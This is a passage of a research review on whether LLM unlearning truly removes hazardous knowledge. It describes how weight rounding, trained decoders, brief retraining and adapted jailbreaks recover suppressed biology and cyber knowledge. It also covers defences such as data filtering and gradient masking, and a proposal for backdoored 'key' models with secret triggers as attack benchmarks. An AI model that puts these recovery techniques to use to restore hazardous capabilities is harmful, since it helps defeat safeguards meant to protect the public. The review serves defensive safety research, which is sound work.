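| Never-trained reference model | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent with KL retain term | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| NPO with KL retain term | 12.4 | 70.9 |

Before their weights were rounded, both unlearned models showed about as little knowledge of the books as the model that had never trained on them. After rounding, they could reproduce much of the text, while the never-trained model still couldn't. Rounding adds no passages from *Harry Potter*, so the recovered text can't have come from the attack.

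At normal precision, models trained by methods with a retain term kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose. After their weights were rounded to 4 bits, they kept 83%. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference, as the explanation predicts. RMU failed too. After 4-bit rounding, the RMU model's score on the books rose from 14.2 to 50.5. Its score on related material that it was meant to keep rose from 0 to 41.8, so rounding restored knowledge that RMU had damaged as well as knowledge it was meant to remove.

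These experiments covered news articles, novels and famous people, but not WMDP, so they don't show how much hazardous biology knowledge would return. They do suggest that knowledge learned through fine-tuning isn't always easy to remove. The novels and the birthdays in Deeb and Roger's tests were both learned that way, but the novels came back after unlearning, while the birthdays mostly did not return after gradient ascent. The size of the weight changes may matter as much as how the model first learned the material.

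Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried larger training steps to keep rounding the weights from restoring unlearned knowledge. They updated only the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set. Rounding then brought back much less, but the model got worse at other tasks, and in one case its score on general trivia questions fell from 6.7 to zero.

### Looking inside the model

Two studies from September 2026 examined the internals of unlearned models. The first, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), investigated whether the activations still contain answers that the model no longer gives.

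A language model's final step, the decoder, turns the last layer's activations into a score for every possible next word. The model then converts the scores into probabilities, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. An activation can therefore change in a direction that affects all the scores equally without affecting the output at all. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that information stored along such a direction can stay in the model however little of it shows. With some assumptions about noise,

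$$I(S;R) \ge \frac{1}{2}\log\!\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}(\mu_S)$$

$S$ is the sensitive content, $R$ the activation, $Z$ the next word and $C$ the text so far. $\mu_S$ is the average position along the hidden direction for each possible $S$, $N(\mu_S)$ measures how spread out those positions are, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise. $\varepsilon$ measures how unequally a move in that direction changes the scores. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the output reveals nothing about $S$ through this direction, but the activation can still reveal a lot. The theorem shows that unlearning could hide knowledge this way, but it doesn't establish whether real methods do.

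To test whether the knowledge remains in the weights, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new decoder for each layer of an unlearned model, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They trained each decoder on 80% of the forget-set questions and tested it on the other 20%. In one example from a news benchmark, three unlearned models each gave a wrong year for a party for Elton John and David Furnish. New decoders attached to a late layer produced the right year from all three.

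The pattern was similar on TOFU and on WMDP's biology questions, which the researchers rewrote to require written answers. Models unlearned with NPO and SimNPO revealed almost nothing in their normal answers, but the new decoders recovered substantial hazardous content. RMU leaked more than either, despite having the lowest multiple-choice score of the three. Earlier tests with simpler probes had suggested that RMU left little knowledge to recover.

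This is good evidence against relying on outputs alone, but it is weaker than the split-facts test. The decoders learned from most of the forget set, and the test questions weren't chosen to be independent of it. TOFU's 400 forget-set questions cover only 20 authors, so what a decoder learns about an author from one question could easily help it answer another. Reisizadeh and colleagues also don't report running the same decoders on a model that never trained on the material, so some of the apparent leakage could be things the decoders learned or guessed.

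The paper proposes a method called PARS, which trains the model to defeat such decoders. After brief retraining on news articles, the PARS model scored 26.8 for reproducing the text, compared with 41.3 for a method designed to resist retraining. That is about 35% lower, although the paper gives the improvement as 61%. The paper doesn't test PARS on WMDP.

#### Measuring where the change went

The second study, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measures how unlearning changes a model's sensitivity to different kinds of text. For each weight $\theta_i$, they calculate how strongly a small change in it would affect the loss on a collection of texts $C$:

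$$\hat F_i(C;\theta) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^{2}, \qquad \Delta(C) = \frac{\|\hat F(C;\theta) - \hat F(C;\theta')\|}{\|\hat F(C;\theta)\|}\times 100\%$$

$\theta$ is the original model and $\theta'$ is the unlearned one. The shift $\Delta$ is calculated for the forget texts, for safe texts from the same field, and for general text from Wikipedia. A precise method should produce a large shift on the forget texts and much smaller shifts on the other two.

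TRIAGE sorts the results into four classes:

- **No-op:** every shift is below 1.5%.
- **Globally destructive:** the shift on general text is above 1% and at least three quarters as large as the larger of the other two.
- **Partially localized:** the shift is larger on the forget texts than on the neighbouring ones.
- **Collateral dominant:** the neighbouring texts shift at least as much as the forget texts.

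Ataee and Triantafillou applied this to 12 methods, four models and three benchmarks. With RMU on Llama-3.1-8B, the shift was 7.05% on WMDP's forget texts, 6.04% on neighbouring texts and 0.24% on general text. RMU therefore had little effect on general text, but it affected safe text on neighbouring topics almost as much as the hazardous biology and cybersecurity text. Perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts text, rose about 10,000-fold on the forget texts and 100-fold on the neighbouring ones.

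TRIAGE's classes can make small differences look important. TRIAGE classifies RMU as partially localized and Adaptive RMU, which has shifts of 6.43% and 6.62%, as collateral dominant. The margin of error on the neighbouring texts is more than one percentage point for both methods, so these results don't clearly distinguish the two methods.

The no-op class is perhaps the most useful for judging whether knowledge has been removed. A method that barely changes how the model responds to hazardous text probably hasn't removed a large body of knowledge, whatever its test scores. But Ataee and Triantafillou are clear that a large shift doesn't prove removal. RMU produces a large shift, and the hazardous knowledge still comes back after brief retraining.

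### Does this matter if nobody can reach the weights?

A customer of a closed model can't retrain it, round its weights or attach a new decoder. If unlearning only has to stop people who type prompts, it could succeed while leaving all the knowledge in place. Deeb and Roger accept this and say that safety doesn't strictly require removing the information.

The objection doesn't apply to models with published weights, because anyone can retrain them, and many users round the weights to 4 bits to run the models at home. The developer of a closed model might also round its weights to cut costs and accidentally bring back some of the knowledge. The developer would then need to repeat the hazard tests on the exact version that customers use.

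The best evidence on prompts comes from Che and colleagues, who asked whether developers could use tampering to anticipate attacks they hadn't yet seen. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five prompt attacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute also supplied a prompt attack that the researchers who built the unlearned models couldn't see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

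Models that recovered more after some kinds of tampering, such as brief training on Wikipedia or removal of their least important weights, also tended to recover more under the private attack. Adding tampering results to a statistical forecast of the worst prompt attack modestly improved it, raising the correlation between forecast and result from 0.77 to 0.83.

The 65 models offer limited variety, since they all come from one small model and most are successive versions from the same eight methods. The forecasts were also poor when the researchers switched to a different test of biology knowledge. The experiments used only single-message prompts. In a separate experiment on nine Llama models, most of them trained to refuse, a private multi-turn attack tended to do better than fine-tuning. People have also had the most success with conversations when attacking defences that withstood automated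 attacks, so tampering can't provide a reliable upper limit on what a determined chatbot user could recover.

Tampering doesn't show how close an attacker limited to prompts is to succeeding. For representation rerouting, tampering recovered 66% accuracy, while the best prompt reached only 28%. That gap could mean that prompts will never reach most of the knowledge, or that nobody has yet designed a good attack for this method, as Łucki and colleagues eventually did for RMU. Until someone can tell which, the developer of a closed model is relying on attackers not finding the right prompt, the same weakness that made refusal training unsatisfactory.

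## Can removal be made to last?

A developer who doesn't want to rely on attackers missing the right prompt can either harden the unlearning so that retraining no longer brings the knowledge back, or act before or during pretraining to keep the model from learning the material at all. Preventing the learning has produced more durable results so far, but it costs more and doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it.

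### Training against a simulated attacker

Retraining works by changing the weights, so a developer can prepare for it by simulating such changes during unlearning. Fan and colleagues did this in 2025 with an existing technique called sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). In simplified form, the loss is

$$\min_\theta\;\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\delta)\Big]+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta), \qquad \delta \approx \rho\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)}{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\|}$$

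Here $\delta$ is a small change to the weights and $\rho$ limits its size. The inner step looks for the change that best restores the model's performance on the forget set, and the outer step adjusts the weights so that even this change restores little. AdvNPO has the same structure, but its simulated attacker changes activations instead of weights.

Finding the worst $\delta$ exactly would take too long, so SAM uses the approximation on the right. It finds the direction that brings the forgotten material back fastest and moves the weights a distance $\rho$ that way. It then calculates the update that would undo the recovery at that point and applies it to the original weights. This takes two gradient calculations per training step instead of one. The aim is a model that does badly on the forget set throughout a small region around its final weights.

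A real attacker can leave that region. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, applied NPO to Llama-3.1-8B with and without SAM, then retrained both models. The score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions returned to 57.7% with SAM and 57.1% without it, compared with 57.6% for the original model. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, also found that SAM's protection got much worse the longer they retrained.

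TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024, simulates a whole fine-tuning run instead of one small step:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(a(\theta))\big]+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $a(\theta)$ is the model's weights after a simulated attack $a$, and the average is over many such attacks. The method comes from meta-learning, which normally prepares a model to learn new tasks in a few steps. TAR instead looks for weights from which the hazardous material is hard to learn.

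In Che and colleagues' tests, TAR withstood tampering but badly damaged the model. O'Brien and colleagues report that a 2024 re-evaluation by Qi and colleagues also found damage to fluency and unrelated abilities, and found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparison because it was expensive and delicate to run. When TAR fails to resist fine-tuning, it is probably partly because it trains only against the attacks its developer simulates, while a real attacker can choose other data, learning rates and run lengths.

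### Why retraining reverses unlearning so quickly

Xiao and colleagues trace this weakness to the directions in which unlearning moves a model's activations. At each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a token's activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. Principal component analysis finds the directions, called components, in which these lists vary most across texts. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and thousands of minor ones for the rest.

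For each component $v_k$, they measure how much of the change made by unlearning is undone by retraining:

$$\text{recovery}_k = \frac{\langle h_u - h_r,\, v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_k\rangle} \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

$h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ are the activations in the original, unlearned and retrained models. If an activation was 10 along some component, fell to 2 after unlearning and rose to 9 after retraining, the recovery is 7/8. The expression on the right is the theoretical prediction, where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component, $T$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ is a constant.

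If a dominant component has 100 times the variance of a minor one, the formula predicts that retraining will have undone only about 3% of the change along the minor component by the time it has undone 95% along the dominant one. Measured recovery was often above 90% for the dominant components and much lower for the minor ones. Unlearning methods mostly change the dominant components, so retraining can easily reverse most of their effect.

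Dominant components carry what many texts have in common, such as their topic and sentence patterns, so training on any similar text pushes the activations back in the same direction. Minor components carry more of what is specific to each text, so the pushes from different texts tend to cancel out.

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) subtracts the average direction and the top few components from each activation before calculating the unlearning loss. Xiao and colleagues added it to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which trains parts of each layer to produce outputs unrelated to their original ones. They also combined it with CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations), an earlier method that removes dominant components from each weight update. They scored the models with the split-facts test.

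| Llama-3.1-8B, WMDP cybersecurity | % after unlearning | % after retraining | Recovery fraction | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | – | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 0.90 | 52.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 0.87 | 49.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 0.94 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 0.82 | 60.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 0.45 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 0.18 | 64.7 |
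| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2 | 28.5 | 0.07 | 65.3 |

The best combinations do much better than RMU and leave MMLU scores almost unchanged. But CIR accounts for most of the gain, and MCU does little without it. Xiao and colleagues describe SAM's benefits as limited and inconsistent, yet on these questions SAM with CIR did better than MCU with CIR. MCU did better on biology, with 26.4% after retraining compared with 31.4% for SAM. The cybersecurity set has only 203 questions, about 41 of them held out, so these gaps are too small to rank the two methods. The scores are average probabilities of the right answer, so they aren't comparable with ordinary WMDP accuracies.

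A control experiment gives the theory better support. With everything else the same, removing the top 32 components left a score of 31.6% after retraining, compared with 36.9% for 32 middle-ranked components and 37.6% for 32 random directions. It therefore seems to matter which components a method avoids.

#### Hidden one fact at a time

These low scores don't establish whether the knowledge is gone, because the split-facts test can miss facts that are hidden separately. If MCU works as its designers say, it may hide them this way, since it makes its changes in components that carry information specific to each text.

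Layered unlearning, which Qian and colleagues proposed in 2025, splits the forget set into several parts and unlearns them in stages. The first stage unlearns part one while training the model to keep the others, the second unlearns parts one and two while keeping the rest, and so on. This is meant to give each part its own inhibiting mechanism, so that an attacker who retrains the model on one part doesn't recover the others. The method could help against someone who has only a few of the texts, but it also makes a failed recovery weaker evidence of removal, because the other parts may still be in the model and only inhibited separately.

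Xiao and colleagues also tried an attack that trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations. It raised the score of their best MCU combination only from 25.8% to 28.7%. They describe this attack as a stronger threat than ordinary retraining, but it recovered less. Someone who has the original model also has no need to attack the unlearned one. They didn't test jailbreaks or rounding of the weights.

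### Copying the behaviour into new weights

Lee and colleagues asked what would happen if unlearning made a model behave exactly like one never trained on the removed material. They pretrained one small model on English and Korean and a reference model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference model's outputs in both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable.

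When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual one relearned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and learned from the same outputs, was about as slow as the reference model. The results were similar when they tried to remove multiplication and division. So two models can behave alike and still differ greatly in what their weights contain.

This suggests a way to make ordinary unlearning last. A developer first unlearns the hazardous material, then trains a new model from random weights to copy the unlearned model's outputs. Many developers already use this process, called distillation, to make smaller, cheaper models. The new model is trained only on the unlearned model's outputs, so it can't learn knowledge that those outputs don't reveal. If they still reveal some of the hazardous material, the new model can learn that too.

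Training a whole new model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned weights instead of replacing them:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard. With $\alpha = 0.6$, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value before the noise is added. Distillation then repairs the damaged model, with the undamaged unlearned model as the teacher. A higher $\alpha$ makes the removal last longer but requires more training to repair the model.

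At its strongest, UNDO resisted relearning about as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the compute that retraining took. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. These results come from the language and arithmetic tests, which used small models with roughly 100 million weights.

UNDO's results on WMDP were less impressive. Gemma-2-2B relearned hazardous material more slowly, but its MMLU score fell by about five points, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. That explanation is plausible but untested. Unlearning first adds little compute if a developer was going to distil the model anyway, but otherwise 60% of a large training run is still a lot of compute to remove one subject.

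### Leaving the texts out

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, some of them on data without hazardous biology. Their filter works in two stages:

- A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific papers in WMDP's biology forget set. Software then searched the training data for documents that contained at least two of these terms. More than 90% of documents passed this check and went straight into the training data.
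- A small classifier read each remaining document and estimated whether it contained hazardous biology. If the estimate was above a threshold, the document was removed.

The stronger version of the filter skipped the classifier and dropped every pretraining document that failed the first check, about 8% of the total. The weaker version did the same for most of training but used the classifier in the final phase, when the data contained more scientific text.

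The study compared filtering with two versions of circuit breaking (also called representation rerouting), one with additional training against changes to the activations and one without. Before any tampering, circuit breaking gave slightly lower scores on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and filtering gave slightly lower scores on the cloze questions. These results alone would give a developer little reason to pay for filtering.

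When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores didn't change. They then fine-tuned on the hazardous papers themselves, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models treated with earlier post-training methods had.

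The Wikipedia result is the better evidence that the knowledge was missing, because there was apparently nothing for the retraining to uncover, while training on the hazardous papers measures how slowly a model learns material it never had.

Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training and took about a day and a half on 80 specialised chips. The larger drawback is that the developer has to decide what to remove before pretraining, because an existing model would have to be retrained to benefit. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) also points out that when the classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous.

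O'Brien and colleagues found no apparent loss of ability outside biology. But they trained their unfiltered model only until it scored about 50% on WMDP biology, well below Zephyr-7B's 64%. A loss that appears only in more capable models would not have shown up in their tests.

#### Filtering words instead of documents

A mostly harmless document can contain a hazardous sentence, and removing the whole document also discards the harmless text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filters individual tokens instead, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the related subject the model should retain. In one version, the model still reads the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them, and in the other, a placeholder replaces them.

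Token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability. The largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

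Rathi and Radford found that models trained with token filtering generalised better from refusal training than unfiltered models did, so a developer may be able to use both safeguards. Filtering could in theory have made refusals worse, because a model may need to recognise a subject to decline questions about it.

### Giving the knowledge a place of its own

Shilov and colleagues handle labelling mistakes differently. Their method, selective gradient masking, lets the model learn the unwanted subject but confines it to a small set of weights, which the developer deletes after training. In their main experiment, they trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer for biology.

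Training on articles labelled as biology can change only the reserved weights. For some of the articles labelled as other subjects, the software switches off the reserved weights, so the model learns to work without them. Training on the remaining articles, which may include undetected biology, can change the whole model as usual.

The method can tolerate undetected biology because the reserved weights soon become the part of the model that is best at biology. An unlabelled biology article then activates those weights, and training on it changes them more than the rest of the model. To measure this, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove, and left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about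 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Virology and vaccine research are much harder to separate than two languages, so far more knowledge could leak into the remaining weights.

On Wikipedia, the masked model lost more biology than filtered models with the same general ability. Training it to a given level of general performance took about 5–6% more computing power than ordinary training. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology to restore its performance on the subject, the same number as for a strictly filtered model, compared with 13 million after RMU. Masking therefore lasted about as long as strict filtering, and its advantage is that it keeps more of the neighbouring subjects.

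It also produces two models from one training run, one with the reserved weights and one without them. This would suit developers who offer two tiers of access. With filtering, they would have to pretrain twice or train one copy on the missing subject afterwards.

Other researchers have since used masking to study ordinary unlearning. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varies the share of training that uses masking to produce models whose biology knowledge is separated from their other knowledge to different degrees. Unlearning did more collateral damage in models where the two kinds of knowledge overlapped more.

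#### Unlearning while the model is still learning

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combine filtering with gradient ascent. They remove medical documents from the training data, then use some of them for one step of gradient ascent after every 50 ordinary training steps. Gradient ascent tends to badly damage a finished model, but here ordinary training continues between the ascent steps and can repair the damage. They suggest this as one reason gradient ascent worked better than the six more elaborate losses they tried.

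The measure of durability was how many tokens of medical papers an attacker had to train each model on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

| Model with 1.03 billion weights | Tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent during pretraining | 2.09 million |

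Gradient ascent made the filtered model about 20 times harder to restore. The advantage was only about threefold for a model with 113 million weights, so it may increase with model size. But every method failed within the attack budget, and 2.09 million tokens is 0.01% of the model's pretraining data.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Filtering alone lasted for about 0.1 million tokens in one study, 85–92 million in another and around 300 million in a third. These numbers measure different things. Glarou and Jaggi and Shilov and colleagues measure how many tokens a filtered model needs before it predicts text in the subject as well as an unfiltered one does. This depends partly on style and vocabulary, which a model can pick up quickly. O'Brien and colleagues test whether the model can answer expert questions, which requires particular facts.

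The attackers also had different unfiltered models to match. Glarou and Jaggi's was trained on educational web pages, so it may not have been very good at predicting medical papers, and an attacker could match it by training on a small number of real papers. Shilov and colleagues' unfiltered model was trained on about 137 million tokens of Wikipedia biology and tested on more Wikipedia biology. The attacker needed about two thirds as much text as the filter had withheld, as one would expect if the attacker has to repeat most of the original training.

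The attacks weren't equally strong either. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the learning rate and schedule that undid the removal fastest in each model, while O'Brien and colleagues used a fixed rate for their main attack. A better-tuned attack might overcome their filtering with fewer than 300 million tokens.

Fine-tuning on even 300 million tokens doesn't take much compute. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be the main difficulty, since collecting truly dangerous texts takes money and expertise. This seems right for a novice, but a group that already has the texts and can understand them probably needs the model less.

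#### Larger models

Results from larger models are encouraging so far. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trend in models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting those proteins but not others, and the loss tended to be greater in larger models, up to 3 billion weights.

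These models are still tiny by the standards of 2026, and the trend could change. Larger models learn more from each example, so the few hazardous documents that a filter misses might teach them more. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists whether larger models need increasingly extensive filtering as an open question.

### What developers do already

Rathi and Radford report that most leading developers use some basic data filtering for safety, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Shilov and colleagues add Anthropic to the list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as promising for open-weight models, but notes that it is expensive on large datasets, makes mistakes and can lower the quality of the data.

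OpenAI ran a worst-case test on gpt-oss, the open-weight model family it released in 2025 after filtering hazardous biology from the training data. Its researchers fine-tuned a model to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and let it browse the web for the biology tasks. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level in both fields. The result is useful evidence about the risk of that release, but it is little help in judging the filter because there was no unfiltered version of the same model to compare.

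### Other ways back to the knowledge

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper. The filtered models did badly from memory but well when the prompt included the abstract. Anyone who connects such a model to a search engine can supply missing facts in the same way, if they are online.

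Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model helped, because it disrupts the processing of hazardous text wherever the text comes from. The combined model got most of the questions wrong even when given the answers. But after fine-tuning, it too could use the abstracts, and none of the defences withstood both attacks together. The developer of a closed model can control the search tool and check what it returns, but nobody can do this for a model whose weights are published.

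A model may also work out facts that the filter removed. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from English documents that only occasionally quoted a few words of it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites several studies in which models drew general conclusions from scattered pieces of training data, and raises the question of whether dangerous capabilities could emerge from data that a filter had approved. Perfect filtering is therefore open to the same objection that Barez and colleagues make to perfect unlearning, which is that a model can recombine harmless knowledge into a harmful capability.

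The same report finds that filtering works best on whole fields of science and engineering, and less well on narrow scientific topics or on tendencies such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on how much precise knowledge a behaviour requires. A model can't describe a laboratory technique it has never read about, but it can be rude without knowing any particular fact. Narrow topics are hard to filter because the surrounding field contains much of the same information, and removing more of that field means giving up more of its legitimate uses.

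Cybersecurity may be the hardest case. The filtering experiments on scientific knowledge described here all removed biology or medicine, where a model needs many specific facts that it can't easily guess. Finding flaws in software depends much more on the ability to read and write code, which developers want their models to have. A filter could remove published attack tools and descriptions of known flaws, but a model good enough at programming might still find new flaws.

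## Does adversarial alignment need simpler and more measurable objectives?

The experiments on unlearning are hard to compare. Two groups attacked the same RMU model with what both called the same attack and recovered very different amounts of knowledge. Estimates of how much training it takes to undo data filtering differ by a factor of about 3,000. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, argue that problems like these affect all research on attacks against language models. They want researchers to spend more time on simpler problems whose results anyone can check. They use "adversarial alignment" to mean a model's ability to keep to its intended training objective when someone manipulates its input. The position paper argues from the history of the field and reports no new experiments.

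### The lesson from image classifiers

In 2014, Szegedy and colleagues reported that a tiny, carefully chosen change to a picture could make an image classifier mislabel it. Over the next decade, researchers proposed many defences, and other researchers broke most of them. Adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence, broke more than 50 defences from leading conferences and journals. A standard attack that already existed when the defence was published would often have been enough to break it.

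This happened in a field with several advantages. The goal was clear because a label is either right or wrong. Researchers limited the attacker to small changes, such as at most 8/255 of each pixel's range. They also had strong automatic attacks that could generally break an undefended classifier of any size.

These advantages made it possible to write down exactly what robustness meant. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ a picture, $\mathcal{C}(x)$ the set of altered pictures that the attacker may use, and $d_{\text{out}}$ a measure of how far apart two outputs are. The worst case is

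$$\delta^*(x) = \max_{\tilde{x}\in\mathcal{C}(x)} d_{\text{out}}\big(f(x), f(\tilde{x})\big)$$

For a classifier, $d_{\text{out}}$ can be 0 when the label stays the same and 1 when it changes. Then $\delta^*(x)$ is 1 if any permitted change to $x$ alters the label and 0 otherwise.

Finding this maximum exactly is infeasible for most practical networks, so researchers close in on it from both sides:

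$$\underline{\delta}(x) \le \delta^*(x) \le \overline{\delta}(x)$$

The worst case must be at least as bad as anything an attacker has already found, so an attack gives a lower bound on it. A certificate gives an upper bound by proving mathematically that no permitted change can alter the output by more than a certain amount.

If an attack finds a permitted change to a picture that switches its label from "cat" to "dog", the lower bound is 1 and the classifier is not robust on that picture. If a certificate proves that no permitted change affects the label, the upper bound is 0 and the classifier is robust there. But if the attack fails and there is no certificate, the bounds are still 0 and 1, and we still don't know whether the classifier is robust on that picture.

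For many published defences, the only evidence of robustness was that attacks had failed. Most certificates either didn't work on large datasets or needed far more computation, and there was a wide gap between what they could prove and what attacks could find. But a defence could make an attack fail without making the classifier any more robust. Some defences added randomness, and others included steps that blocked the gradients an attacker follows. Attacks that averaged over the randomness or approximated the blocked steps broke most of these defences.

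### What language models lack

Research on language models has none of these advantages. A model's output is a probability distribution over texts of any length, and no formula measures how much more harmful one text is than another. People disagree about what counts as harmful, and a reply can fall between refusing and helping, for example by agreeing to help but giving wrong instructions.

Researchers also combine different problems in a single score. HarmBench, the collection of harmful requests that Zhang, Yang and colleagues used to test unlearning, includes requests for copyrighted text. Some developers never trained their models to withhold such text, so a model can lose points for a design choice unrelated to resisting attacks.

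There is also no agreed limit on the input. Limiting attackers to small changes made sense for images, because replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog doesn't fool the classifier. An attacker can give a language model any text, and Rando and colleagues point out that it isn't clear which successes should count. For example, a model that repeats the attacker's own harmful text on request produces harmful output but gives the attacker no new information.

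Automatic attacks are also weaker against language models than against image models. An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly and see whether this helps, but can't change a word slightly, and the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length. People still write better jailbreaks than software finds, and automatic attacks fail on many requests even when the model has no defence. In 2024, Andriushchenko and colleagues got close to a 100% success rate by combining prompts written by people with automatic search. Schwinn and colleagues conclude that current automatic attacks make models look more robust than they are. For example, RMU withstood the standard automatic attack until Łucki and colleagues adapted the attack.

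### Smaller problems with checkable answers

In a typical jailbreak study, researchers collect a wide range of harmful requests, optimise an attack towards a proxy goal, and use an LLM to judge whether the answers are harmful. Choices at each stage can change the result, and so can an update to the judge model, even if the researchers change nothing. Schwinn and colleagues propose that some studies should instead isolate one part of the problem and measure it well.

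A narrow dataset can make the objective simpler and easier to measure. For example, if the forbidden behaviour is using slurs, a simple program can check the output against a list, and nobody has to decide what "harmful" means. Researchers could release other narrow datasets one at a time, each for a different kind of harm.

Another way is to replace "harmful output" with a simple proxy objective. In the paper's most concrete example, researchers fine-tune a model to withhold a key unless the input contains a secret trigger, and the attacker has to find an input that makes the model reveal the key.

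Suppose the key $k$ is a random eight-digit number and the trigger is $t$. After training,

$$\pi_\theta(k\,|\,t) \approx 1, \qquad \pi_\theta(k\,|\,x) \approx 0 \ \text{ for ordinary inputs } x,$$

and the attacker looks for the input that gives

$$\max_x\, \log \pi_\theta(k\,|\,x)$$

A random guess would be right once in 100 million tries, so a model that prints the key has almost certainly leaked it, and a program can confirm this by comparing two strings. The probability the model assigns to the key also measures an attack's progress before it succeeds. If one attack raises this probability from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-6}$ and another raises it to $10^{-2}$, neither is likely to get the key in a single try, but the second is better.

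The main benefit of the key model is that the researchers know a successful input exists, because they built it in. A failed attack on this model therefore means the search was poor, whereas a failed attack on an ordinary model could also mean the model is robust. Deeb and Roger checked their retraining test in a similar way, using birthdays they had hidden in the weights.

The key model may be a poor guide to real jailbreaks, though. If the trigger is a long random string and similar inputs give no hint of it, even a very good search could miss it. Real models seem to have many more successful jailbreaks, so the best attack on the key model might not work best on them. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that companies could provide their own key-hiding models, since academics know little about how commercial safeguards work.

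They also suggest a simpler proxy, the probability that the model starts its answer by agreeing to help. This proxy can mislead. Against RMU, the standard attack aimed for that kind of opening and failed, even though the model still had the knowledge. A proxy objective has to suit the defence as well as be easy to measure.

The remaining proposals concern how researchers work:

- Academics should concentrate on open models, where anyone can repeat an attack on the same weights, and compete less to break the newest commercial model, which its developer may change without notice.
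- Developers of commercial models should give researchers access to fixed versions for a guaranteed period.
- The field should run community leaderboards that test attacks and defences under the same settings, and reviewers should discourage the use of attacks that have no public code.

### How reliable are the judges?

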